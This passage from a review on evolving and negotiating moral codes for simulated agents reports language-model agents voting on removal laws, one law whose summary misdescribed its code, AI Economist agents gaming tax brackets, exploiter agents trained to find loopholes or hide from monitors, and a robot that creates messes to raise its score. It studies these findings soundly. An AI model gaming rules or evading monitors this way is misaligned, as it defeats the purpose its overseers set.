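With a capacity of 100, the law gives five agents a quota of 10 fish each, more than they need. With a capacity of 56, the quota is 5.6, and the sandbox rejects the law unless the agents have savings, because it doesn't allow a quota that would starve an agent. With four agents, the quota is exactly 7. A group of five in the smaller lake therefore has to live on savings, remove a member or let one starve.

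Rehm compared groups with and without lawmaking at three levels of supply. There were 40 runs of each combination, five for each of eight language models. The outcome is the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving:

| Food supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful (capacity 100) | 52.5% | 75% |
| Barely enough (falls to 65) | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five (falls to 56) | 0% | 2.5% |

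The gain with plentiful food has a p-value of 0.035, which rises to 0.211 after correction for the six such comparisons Rehm made. The effect also varies by model. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0 to 4 successes out of 5, while groups of Mistral Small 4 fell from 3 to 1. Self-government probably helps when food is plentiful, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

Lawmaking hardly helped when there was too little food. Rehm tried three changes. Giving the group a treasury of 100 fish and letting the models reason at length before they acted each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote raised it to 15%, though that increase could be due to chance.

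Groups with a treasury and groups with extended reasoning both had a success rate of 27.5%, but the successful societies were very different. In ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury, all five agents survived because they voted to share the reserve. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members. The measure treats these successes as equal because it counts starvation but not exile. An outer loop that used it as group fitness would therefore not favor societies that kept everyone over those that exiled members.

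This experiment makes Hutchins's 2024 doubt about language models negotiating a code outdated. Rehm's agents discussed their situation, turned proposals into working code, repaired faulty drafts and lived under the laws that passed. They were much worse at agreeing on the laws they needed.

### How the ballot affects who has to leave

Across all three levels of supply, the agents put 2,171 laws to a vote, and about one in five could remove a member. When the sandbox report named the agents who would be removed, only 1.6% of these removal laws passed, compared with 35.4% of laws that limited catches. When removal depended on a condition that hadn't yet arisen, the ballot named nobody, and 7.1% passed.

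Agents often voted against laws they had written themselves. They nearly always wrote general criteria, such as removing the newest members, and learned whom a law would affect only when the sandbox ran it. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own removal laws 85% of the time when they targeted another agent and 3% of the time when they targeted itself.

To separate the possible causes, Rehm took one law from a game and put different versions to a vote in a fixed situation. The law removes any agent that can't meet its needs once the fish stock falls below a threshold. With a high threshold, the law removed an agent immediately, the ballot included that agent's name, and approval was 8.3%. With a low threshold, it removed nobody at first, and approval was 54.7%.

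This difference combines the effect of a name with the effect of delay, so a second experiment varied them separately:

| What the ballot showed | Approval when another agent goes | Approval when the voter goes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now, no name | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Removal now, named | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Removal later, no name | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| Removal later, named | 50.6% | 15.3% |

Delay has the largest effect on support for a removal, and naming someone matters mainly when that person is the voter. Naming the voter cuts support for a deferred removal by 38.6 points, while naming somebody else cuts it by 5.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

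The voters usually understood what they were approving. Two thirds of those who voted on the deferred law mentioned the removal when giving their reasons. Showing voters the source code instead of a summary lowered approval of both versions, but the gap remained wide, at 35.4% against 4.2%.

Some of this gap is reasonable. A law that removes someone only if the lake nearly empties is milder than one that removes someone today, and it may never take effect, so an agent can vote differently on the two without necessarily being inconsistent. But voters faced the same risk of removal whether or not the ballot named them, and they could have worked out that risk from the catches it listed. Their sharp reaction to seeing their own names suggests that many hadn't.

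In the games, one deferred law passed by five votes to nothing, with a report that showed all five agents remaining in the group. Two rounds later it removed four of them. Another law was described as a fair lottery, but its code selected agents for removal by length of membership. The agents had voted on a summary, so an inaccurate description could mislead them.

The agents' willingness to leave also depended on the prompt. In another set of ballots with too little food for five agents, 34% of voters accepted their own removal. Adding a note that praised sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, while adding one about putting one's own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. Telling voters that removal required evidence of wrongdoing and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 points. Telling them that the removed agent would not survive reduced it by only 10.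 An experimenter who wants to know what norms a group of language models would choose for itself therefore has to vary the prompt, because the result may otherwise depend more on one sentence in the instructions than on the group.

### Choosing between the methods

Evolution suits a world that the designer can simulate accurately and that will change little once the rules are in use. It can test dozens of constitutions before anyone has to follow one, and it takes few enough resources to repeat when conditions change. But the designer has to notice the change, because agents that follow instructions faithfully will keep obeying a harmful rule. Evolution also suits Hutchins's purpose better in one respect, because it produces a single code that an experimenter can run many times and analyze rule by rule. Each deliberating group writes a different code, which makes it hard to attribute the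 outcome to any particular rule.

Deliberation makes more sense when conditions will vary in ways that the designer can't predict but the agents can observe. It needs a way to carry out the agents' decisions, such as executable laws, because a fine has no effect if nobody collects it. It also needs ballots that show what a law would do both today and in a future crisis. A sandbox could test each proposal in a simulated shortage and report which agents would be removed, although Rehm's results suggest that agents would then reject more of the laws that might save the group.

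Neither method helps much where the rules are not the main problem. Trading agents needed to judge individual offers, and hungry fishing communities needed food or longer reasoning more than the power to make rules. The choice of method may also depend on the model. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, organised language-model agents into structures based on seven historical governments and found that the best structure varied with the model and the task.

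Niranjani and colleagues propose combining the two methods by evolving a constitution in advance and then letting the agents amend it as conditions change. Such a group could repeal the duty to contribute when the multiplier is 0.75, but it could also repeal the punishment of free-riders when the multiplier is 1.5. Nobody has yet tested which rules agents would keep.

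## Testing evolved rules for loopholes, brittleness and hostility to outsiders

A moral code that scores highly in a search or wins a majority vote may still be bad in several ways, each of which needs its own test. Agents may obey its wording but defeat its purpose. It may work only with the partners, group size and running time of the original experiment. Its high score may be luck, or its followers may prosper at the expense of others whose results were not scored.

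### Tax avoidance in the AI Economist

The best-known case of learners gaming a rule comes from a simulated tax system. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), four agents of unequal skill gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Each episode has ten tax periods. A neural network called the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each period, and the program collects the tax and shares it equally at the end. The planner learns to raise the product of equality (one minus the Gini coefficient) and productivity (total income).

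The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduces their total tax when the rate on high incomes is lower than the rate on middle incomes. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 50 + 50 = 100 coins in tax. An agent that earns nothing in the first period and 200 coins in the second earns the same total and also follows the rules, but pays only 50 + 10 = 60.

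The planner's taxes nevertheless scored 16% higher than the next best system, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which the agents also gamed. The planner's score already reflects the avoidance, because the planner and agents learned at the same time. Zheng and colleagues see little point in training a planner on agents with fixed behaviour, since real agents would respond to the new taxes. A search that tests each new code on agents trained under an older one does not account for how agents would learn to get around the new code.

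When Zheng and colleagues had people play a version of the game for money, some used another tactic, blocking others from areas with resources or trapping them in corners. The software agents did not do this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they had switched off trade for the human players. An agent that can sell to its neighbours gains less by walling them in. If they are right, a loophole that doesn't benefit agents in the training world can start to benefit them after a small change, such as removing trade.

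### Searching for loopholes with fresh learners

An experimenter can look for loopholes deliberately by freezing the code and training new agents against it:

1. Take a group that does well under the code, and freeze its members' policies along with the rules, the monitor and the fines.
2. Replace one member with a learner that receives only its own reward. Train it for much longer than the search allowed.
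3. Repeat this with several learners. Some should start from scratch and others from a copy of a trained member.
4. Train two or three learners together with a shared reward, because some tricks need accomplices.
5. Let the other members learn again, to see whether they copy the trick or find a defence.

The experimenter then compares each learner with the member it replaced. If the learner earns more while the monitor reports breaches, the fines or the detection rate is too low. If it earns more without any reported breach and the others earn less, it has probably found a loophole or a way to hide from the monitor. If it earns more and no other member earns less, it has found a better strategy, which a good code should allow.

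*Melting Pot* includes agents like these, called exploiters. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* describes training each exploiter for up to a billion steps against one fixed set of partners. Exploiters sometimes scored lower than agents that had never met those partners. In some competitive games, the partners were too strong for a beginner to learn much against them, whereas agents that trained together had faced opponents that improved gradually. An exploiter's failure is therefore weak evidence that a code has no loopholes, which is why some learners should start from a trained copy.

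The search can also exploit the score, much as agents exploit the code. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns fitness for every mess it clears and so learns to make new ones. In Cleanup, waste arrives equally fast in a clean river and in one kept just clean enough for apples to grow, so a score that counted only the squares cleaned would be the same for both. To catch this, the experimenter should evaluate the winning code on outcomes the search never used.

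Lehman also suggests generating test cases with evolutionary methods that collect many different solutions. A search for loopholes using such a method would keep every new kind of trick it found, including the less profitable ones. The experimenter could then store each trick as a hand-coded agent and run it against all later codes, which takes far less computing than training another exploiter.

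### Unfamiliar partners, newcomers and larger groups

Agents that train together adapt to each other's habits, so a code may seem to work only because everyone present learned it in the same company. Melting Pot tests for this by mixing the agents under test with bots that trained separately. It has three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly tested agents, with a few strangers | A few strangers can undermine the group's cooperation |
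| Visitor | Mostly strangers, with a few tested agents | The tested agents can't adapt to local conventions |
| Universalisation | Copies of one tested agent | The agent relies on others for work it never does itself |

The main score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. The designers make the bots by rewarding particular events in training and sometimes chaining the resulting behaviours with a short program. One bot in Cleanup, for example, cleans only if others are cleaning. Tests of moral codes could usefully add a bot that obeys only when others can see it and one that stops obeying after another agent cheats it.

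These tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training scores. In two of the games, including a version of the Stag Hunt, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as selfish agents with the same learning algorithm. Among strangers, their scores fell much closer to those of an agent acting at random. Because they had met only cooperators in training, defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, a public goods game, however, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random.

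People can tailor their entries to a test even when its partners are kept secret. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams faced 51 unseen scenarios. The winner reportedly used hard-coded policies for particular environments, and the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation. An average over all the scenarios would hide this difference, so researchers need to report results separately for scenarios that depend on the norm.

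A similar contest for language-model agents also found overfitting, with several participants reporting much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that required agents to follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Gemma 2 is far behind current models, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the overfitting is a more lasting concern.

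Group size can break a rule even if the partners stay the same. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 and $n$ players, a player who keeps all 10 tokens gains

$$10\left(1 - \frac{1.5}{n}\right).$$

Free-riding gains a player 7.5 tokens in a group of 6 and 8.75 in a group of 12. A fine of 8 tokens that is always imposed therefore deters free-riding in the smaller group but not in the larger one. A search that used only groups of 6 would not favor a fine of 10 over a fine of 8, even though a fine of 10 works at any group size. Rules also need testing under different incentives, because the duty to contribute made its followers poorer when the multiplier was lower.

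An experimenter can test whether a society is able to pass on its rules by replacing members with untrained agents at an increasing rate, and recording how long each newcomer takes to comply and how much damage it does before then. The experimenter should report results for obligations and prohibitions separately, because in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation a prohibition survived rapid turnover while obligations disappeared.

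### Axelrod's norms game after a million generations

A norm can also pass every test in a short run and collapse in a longer one. Axelrod's norms game has 20 agents, each with two traits that range from 0 to 1 in eight steps. Boldness determines when an agent defects, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. A round works like this:

1. Each agent gets one chance to defect. The program draws a number $S$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance that any given agent would see the defection.
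2. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than $S$. It gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1.
3. Each witness may punish the defector. This costs the witness 2 points and the defector 9.

After four rounds, the agents reproduce. Those with payoffs at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below have none, and the rest have one. Small random mutations change the traits.

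Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations and got three different outcomes, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse because punishing others lowers an agent's own score. Axelrod then added a metanorm. If an agent sees a defection and doesn't punish it, any of the 18 other agents that notices can punish that agent, with the same losses to punisher and punished as before. With the metanorm, the norm took hold in all five runs.

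Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran both versions 1,000 times for a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, the norm was established in nearly all runs after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed later.

The payoffs help to explain why. Selection favours agents that do better than others, and a defector pulls ahead by 4 points, because it gains 3 while everyone else loses 1. If all the others are fully vengeful, it can expect to lose $19 \times 9 \times S = 171S$ through punishment, while each of them spends $2S$ on average. Its lead is therefore

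$$4 - 171S + 2S = 4 - 169S,$$

which is positive when $S$ is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The only defections that still pay are ones that hardly anybody sees.

Witnesses have little reason to punish such defections. If $S$ is 0.5%, a witness that does nothing can expect to lose 18 × 0.005 × 9 = 0.81 points to meta-punishment, whereas one that punishes loses 2. Forgiving agents become more common, the threat of punishment weakens, and boldness becomes advantageous again. Chance also contributes, because vengefulness has no effect on payoffs while nobody defects, so it can drift downwards over many generations and be too low when a bold agent next appears.

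Galan and Izquierdo also changed Axelrod's settings one at a time, always with the metanorm in place:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | The norm collapsed much sooner |
| Meta-punishment at a tenth of the price to both sides | The norm collapsed quickly |
| A gain of 10 from defecting instead of 3 | The norm lasted in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing two random agents | The norm collapsed quickly |

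The same arithmetic explains the third result, which seems counterintuitive. With a larger temptation, agents gain from defecting at values of $S$ up to 11/169, or 6.5%. More defections are then visible, so witnesses that ignore them are more likely to be caught, and vengefulness stays high. Regular challenges may therefore leave a norm sturdier than years without any.

In one round of Axelrod's original model, an agent could gain 3 points by defecting and lose up to 3,078 through meta-punishment. Axelrod also gave agents a single trait for punishing defectors and for punishing those who fail to punish. Galan and Izquierdo expect that if these were separate traits, agents that obeyed the norm but never enforced it would spread, and the norm would be unlikely to last.

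A short run can only show that a metanorm delays collapse. It is fair to object that no society keeps the same rules and payoffs for a million generations, but a generation in this model does not correspond to any fixed length of time. Starting conditions can't preserve the norm in the long run, because mutation can turn any population into any other. Without mutation, as *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out, a population of identical agents would never change.

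Five short runs, covering 500 generations in total, are weak evidence that a norm will last. If the norm had a constant 0.6% chance of collapsing in each generation, it would survive all 500 with a probability of $0.994^{500}$, or about 5%. Five runs without a collapse are therefore barely compatible with a norm that lasts only about 170 generations on average. In general, the highest collapse rate that the data can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of generations without a collapse. The experimenter can also damage the norm on purpose, for example by halving every agent's vengefulness, and see whether it recovers.

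### Kindness within the group and war outside it

The tests so far concern a code's effects on its own followers, but selection between groups can also favour behaviour that helps a group by harming its neighbours. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates how this might have happened among early humans. Its agents are either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because fighters risk death for their group.

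The simulation has 20 groups of 26 agents, all of them tolerant and selfish at the start. As Choi and Bowles (2007) explain in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, each generation goes through these steps:

1. Two groups meet. The chance of a peaceful meeting is the share of tolerant agents in one group times the share in the other. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant agents from both groups benefit from one another.
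2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference $\Delta$ between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. The group with more fighters wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$, and otherwise there is a draw.
3. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If one side loses, each of its remaining members dies with probability $2.5\Delta$. Children of the winning group replace the dead.
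4. Within each group, altruists pay into a public good that benefits everyone. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, with some mutation.
5. A quarter of each group migrates.

Suppose that in one group 60% of members are parochial altruists and 30% are tolerant, and in the other 30% are parochial altruists and 60% are tolerant. Their meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, and a hostile meeting leads to war with probability 0.3, so the chance of war is about 25%. The stronger group wins 65% of these wars, and 75% of the losers who survived the fighting then die.

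Within a group, altruists and parochial agents both have fewer offspring than tolerant, selfish ones. Choi and Bowles found that altruism and parochialism could spread only together, because groups with many parochial altruists conquered others. Over the long run, the population spent most of its time in one of two states and switched between them rarely and abruptly. In one, nearly everyone was tolerant and selfish, and the groups lived in peace. In the other, parochial altruists dominated and 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the figure that archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans.

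Generosity was therefore common mainly in the warlike state. An experimenter who scored each group by its contributions to the public good would rank the warriors above the peaceful traders. Counting wars as well would not fully correct this ranking, because wars became less frequent when every group had many fighters and the groups were evenly matched.

The result depends on strong assumptions, particularly that only altruists fight and that the winners' children replace the dead. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruists rarer. The agents inherit traits instead of following a written code, so the simulation can't show how often evolved codes would be hostile. It does show that a search for codes risks producing hostile ones if codes spread when their followers displace other groups.

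If each society runs alone, the search can neither reward nor detect aggression toward outsiders. "Never rob a member of the group" and "never rob anyone" get the same score because there are no outsiders to rob. Lehman makes a related point about evolutionary robotics, where simulated worlds usually contain only what the task requires, so a robot has nothing else to damage.

The remedy is to add outsiders and measure what happens to them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) suggests recording the average reward of the background bots and how equally they share it. To test a moral code, these results should be compared with those from a run in which agents without the code replace its followers. If the followers' total rises from 60 to 85 points while the outsiders' total falls from 60 to 30, the code has raised group fitness by 25 points but lowered the combined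 total by 5.

### Hutchins's failure modes as experiments

Hutchins expects tribalism wherever groups have few dealings with each other, even without selection for warriors. Suppose robbing an outsider brings 10 points once but ends a trade worth 2 points per meeting. Robbery then brings more points than trade if the two would have met fewer than five more times. An experimenter can vary the number of meetings and see at what number agents start robbing outsiders.

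Unequal power makes this worse. Hutchins argues that no person is strong enough to rule alone, because a few weaker people can combine against the strongest. But a nation can conquer another and add the loser's resources to its own, and an AI system might do the same with computing power. War is also more likely in Choi and Bowles's model when groups are unequal in strength. Hutchins's groups attack when they gain from it, whereas each of Choi and Bowles's fighters would expect more offspring if it stopped being a parochial altruist. Greater gains from trade should help in both cases, because hostile agents then have more to lose.

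Hutchins names seven failure modes and considers all but the last suitable for experiments. Most of them translate into changes to the two-group world with two foods and a river:

| Failure mode | Change to the world | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One agent needs no group | Make one agent better than all the others combined | It ignores the code without loss |
| Tribalism | Reduce meetings between the groups | Agents keep the rules only with their own group |
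| Unequal power between groups | Give one group a stronger beam | The stronger group takes food instead of trading |
| A state too strong or too weak | Let the enforcer keep the fines, or cut its budget | It fines the innocent, or gangs take over |
| Self-sufficiency | Let one group harvest both foods well | It stops cleaning the river that others use |
| No empathy | Remove the monitor for some periods | Agents harm others as soon as it pays |
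| Too narrow a moral sphere | Add beings that can't trade, fight or complain | Their numbers fall while the group's score rises |

The last row differs from the others because an experiment can measure the harm to such beings but can't settle whether that harm should count, a question Hutchins leaves open.

### Lucky winners and weak rivals

Some codes look good only because of how researchers chose or compared them. Suppose a search tests 30 equally good codes, each with a true average of 70 tokens. Individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 tokens. If each code gets four runs, its average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$ tokens.

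Any one code has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true value, which here means 80 or more. The chance that none of the 30 does so is $0.977^{30}$, or about one half. Half of all such searches will therefore return a winner with a score of at least 80, although no code is better than any other. On average, the best of 30 scores lies 2.04 standard errors above the truth:

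| Runs per code | Standard error | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 80.2 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 75.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 72.0 |

A hand-written code with a true average of 75 tokens, tested once on four runs, would score about 75. The researchers would report that the evolved code had beaten it by 5 tokens, when the hand-written code is really 5 tokens better. Testing more codes increases the bias from picking the top scorer, to 2.5 standard errors for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

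The codes in a real search differ in true quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but by less than it seems. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 5, the winner of a search with four runs per code will score about 84 but have a true quality of about 77. Half of its apparent lead over the average is luck, and new runs of the winner would reveal this.

A small number of runs can also hide a code's failures. If a code collapses in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all succeed. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. *Melting Pot 2.0* bases its benchmark results on three training runs per environment, which may be enough to compare average rewards but not to find rare failures.

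A weak baseline, like luck, can make an evolved code look better than it is. In *The AI Economist*, the planner learned to maximise equality times productivity, while Saez's formula has a different objective and was designed for a single tax period. The planner also had data on the whole map and everyone's possessions. Part of its 16% lead may come from these advantages. In the games with human players, a fixed schedule based on the planner's taxes did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, but better on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. A search over fixed tax rates, with the same objective and the same amount of computing, would have been a stronger baseline.

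Trying the method on a problem with a known answer also helps. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did this with simple one-step economies in a later *AI Economist* paper, and their planner recovered the tax policy that is optimal in economic theory. A search for moral codes could start with the six-player public goods game, where the experimenter can calculate which fines will work.

### Tests to apply to a published result

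The first four checks need only the paper, the next five need its simulation program, and the last needs a second team of researchers. From the fifth on, the checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

1. Count the independent runs and look at each result, not just the average. One collapse in ten may matter more than a high mean.
2. Find out how many codes the researchers tried, and whether the winner's reported score comes entirely from fresh runs.
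3. Check what the rival codes had to work with. They should have had the same objective, information and number of attempts.
4. List who and what the score leaves out, such as dead agents, outsiders and the food left at the end.
5. Run the winning code at least ten times longer. Then weaken enforcement for a while and see whether the norm recovers.
6. Change the payoffs, the group size, the detection rate and the learning or selection method, one at a time.
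7. Add strangers, first as a minority and then as a majority, and replace some members with untrained newcomers.
8. Put a second, weaker group in the world and compare its outcome with and without the code's followers.
9. Freeze the code and train new selfish agents against it, alone and in teams, for longer than the original search did.
10. Ask another team to rebuild the simulation from the written description and repeat the main result.

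## Judging whether an evolved rule is a moral one

A code that passes all these tests works well for the group that follows it, but it may still be unjust, or as unrelated to morality as a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Calling it moral requires an argument about what morality is, such as the one Hutchins offers.

### Moral codes as protocols for cooperation

For Hutchins, a moral code is a protocol for cooperation. If agents with different goals all gain by working together, they need shared rules about what nobody may do and what everyone must do, and those rules are their morality. The best code has the highest expected value for the individual agents in a group that adopts it. Hutchins thinks human morality developed through a slow search for better codes, as groups that had them displaced other groups or had their ideas copied.

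An agent can also work towards such a code by reasoning. Suppose that agent A sees agent C empty B's food store:

1. A first makes a naive judgement, which is purely selfish. The theft is good for A if B is a competitor and bad if B is a trading partner.
2. A then makes a categorical judgement about this type of action. Theft usually disrupts trade, so it is bad for A in general.
3. Finally, A makes a moral judgement by imagining that everyone may take stored food. Nobody would bother to store any, which would hinder most agents' plans, so theft is wrong. To judge a possible duty, such as a tax, A imagines that everyone has to pay it and compares the costs with the benefits.

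The last step is Kant's test of whether a rule is universalisable. Unlike Kant, Hutchins does not assume that agents are rational or will reach the same conclusions. The agents can bargain over the code, and they don't have to agree on why a rule is good.

### Universalising an action by experiment

A simulation can replace imagination in the third step. In the public goods game, permission to withhold tokens fails the test with selfish learners, who all withhold, but passes with utilitarians, who keep contributing. A duty to contribute passes when the multiplier is 1.5 but fails when it is 0.75. The result therefore applies only to agents and environments like those in the experiment.

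Whether an action passes the universalisability test also depends on how the experimenter describes it. Hutchins uses universalisability to explain why most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but condemn pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. He argues that pushing the man is murder, and that there would be chaos if anyone could commit murder whenever they thought it would improve the world. But pulling the lever also kills someone who would otherwise have lived, so if the action is described as "killing one person to save five", both cases pass or both fail. Hutchins replies that the engineer at the lever has to make a decision. However, the bystander on the bridge has to make one too. In a simulation, whoever writes the rule chooses the description before the experiment starts.

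### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests a prediction of morality-as-cooperation, a theory on which Hutchins builds. If morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, as the theory holds, people everywhere should approve of behaviour that solves those problems. The theory lists seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Each solves a different problem in game theory. Deference, for example, lets rivals settle a dispute without a fight.

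The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from ethnographies of 60 societies. They found 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open stealing as a show of dominance. Respect for property appeared as a value in 54 societies and helping family in 47, but dividing resources fairly appeared in only 9.

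The near-perfect score is partly due to the method. Coders could count a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The study also recorded whether a society held a value, but not how strongly or which value prevailed when two conflicted. Many moral disagreements are about such conflicts. In a comment published with the paper, the philosopher David Wong points out that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father.

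Strong evidence shows that people widely approve of cooperation, but it doesn't show that morality consists only of cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that people also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite bans on selling kidneys, which prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. Curry and colleagues reply that disgust is a moral matter only when it bears on cooperation, as when a carelessly handled corpse could infect others. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* nevertheless criticises the theory for neglecting disgust.

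A defender could probably link almost any taboo to cooperation, so the theory needs predictions that could fail. It predicts that people will condemn an unprovoked blow, approve of the same blow as punishment, and regard it as morally neutral in some contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. If Bloom is right, however, a search that scores only cooperation will miss part of what people mean by morality.

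### Success and rightness

Even complete agreement among societies would not establish what is right. Curry says in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* that everyone agrees cooperating is "the right thing to do", but this describes only what people believe. The cooperative behaviours in the study include taking revenge, obeying chiefs and going to war for one's group, and many people think that at least one of these is often wrong. Evolutionary success does not establish what is right either, since a harmless taboo can spread by giving a group practice at enforcement, and warlike groups can displace peaceful ones.

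One reply is that "right" means only "good for cooperation". This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that an oppressive code is right if it is good for cooperation. Suppose six agents earn 10 points each with no code. Five of them then adopt a code that makes the sixth their servant, and they earn 13 each while the servant earns 5. The group's total rises from 60 to 70. If nobody knew beforehand who would serve, each agent would expect 11.7 points, so the code beats having no code even by Hutchins's standard of expected value. If the servant would earn only 2 points in exile, it has no reason to leave, and the code is stable.

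Hutchins also describes moral codes as social contracts that agents accept voluntarily because the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The servant might accept this contract too, but only because refusing would be worse.

A better reply is that oppression is usually wasteful. If a code without a servant gave everyone 12 points, the total would be 72, and a thorough search would select that code. Oppression may often be wasteful, but on this argument the servant's freedom depends on a 2-point difference in the group's total. A designer who wants to protect the servant even when that lowers the total has to build the protection into the score.

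Beings with nothing to offer are in a weaker position than the servant, because the group loses nothing by ignoring them. Self-interest can justify some protection for the very weak, since any member might fall ill and then want help, but it can't justify protecting animals in the same way, because no member will become one. Animals need a sponsor, such as Hutchins's agent that values biodiversity, and a sponsor may have little bargaining power. In his sketch of how the negotiations might end, the agent that wants profit sells steel to the paperclip maker, while the biodiversity agent looks on helplessly.

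### Duties that allow no excuses

Many moral rules seem to bind people whether or not others comply. Most people think torture would be wrong even if everyone else practised it. A protocol for cooperation looks more like a traffic convention, which people have reason to follow mainly because others do.

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply, with a model in which cooperation itself can favour categorical rules. People first choose whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing normally takes less from them than it gives others, but it takes more from someone in hardship, such as illness. Observers see who contributed, but can't reliably tell real hardship from an excuse, and they then decide whom to trust. Under a rigid norm, they trust only contributors, while under a flexible norm they also trust anyone who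 seems to have had a good reason not to contribute.

Suppose that 20% of people face hardship, and that free-riders who don't face it successfully claim it a quarter of the time. Contributing lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 normally and by 2 in hardship. Trusting someone lowers an observer's payoff by 1 but returns 2 if that person reciprocates, so trust is worthwhile only if at least half of people reciprocate. People give the next round a weight between 0 and 1, with every value equally common for simplicity. In the model, those with a weight above 0.5 reciprocate.

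Under the flexible norm, half of the people in hardship would reciprocate, which is 10% of the population. But 26.7% of the population appears to have an excuse: the 20% who face hardship and another 6.7% who are pretending. Only 37.5% of this group (10 out of 26.7) would reciprocate, so observers lose by trusting them and the flexible norm collapses. Under the rigid norm, 70% of contributors reciprocate, and observers keep trusting them. However, some people then contribute even in hardship, when contributing harms them more than it benefits others.

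An outer loop could test this account by making excuses harder to verify and checking whether the evolved codes lose their exceptions. But the account answers only part of the objection. These rules are rigid about excuses, but people follow them because observers reward those who do. A person in the model would have no reason to contribute if nobody else complied and nobody was watching. The account helps explain why people feel that duties are unconditional, but it doesn't show that any duty is unconditional.

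### The designer's values and the agents' lack of feeling

A search may also return only what its designer put in, such as the evolved constitution's ban on violence. The best reply is that the designer chooses the goal and the search finds the means, which can be surprising. The tax code tuned for "fairness" trapped honest agents in poverty, which would lead most designers to revise their formula. Philosophers likewise revise a principle when it leads to an unacceptable outcome in a thought experiment.

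The designer still has to judge that the outcome is unacceptable. Using several scores reduces dependence on any one. If the same rule wins whether the search maximises the total, the minimum or the product of payoffs, the choice among those three matters little. But all three include only the payoffs of agents the designer included.

Bloom objects that the theory does not explain why people regard cooperation as a duty rather than as something they merely like, such as ice cream. Rats and dogs cooperate too, presumably without any concept of right and wrong. In another comment on the paper, the economist Herbert Gintis connects morality with the pleasure people take in keeping the rules, their shame at breaking them and their offence when others break them. A Q-learner has only a table of numbers, so by this standard a group of Q-learners that punishes free-riders may have a convention but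 not a morality.

Hutchins can reply that agents don't need shared reasons or feelings to follow and enforce a code. That is a good defence of calling it a code, but it leaves out much of why morality matters, since a Q-learner isn't harmed when it "starves". This objection is weaker if people want to use the rules elsewhere, because a rule against deception that evolved among unfeeling programs could still protect people from harm.

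### Four moral types among simulated hunter-gatherers

Whether moral agents survive is a question that simulations can address directly. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, created a society of hunter-gatherers from language-model agents. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type:

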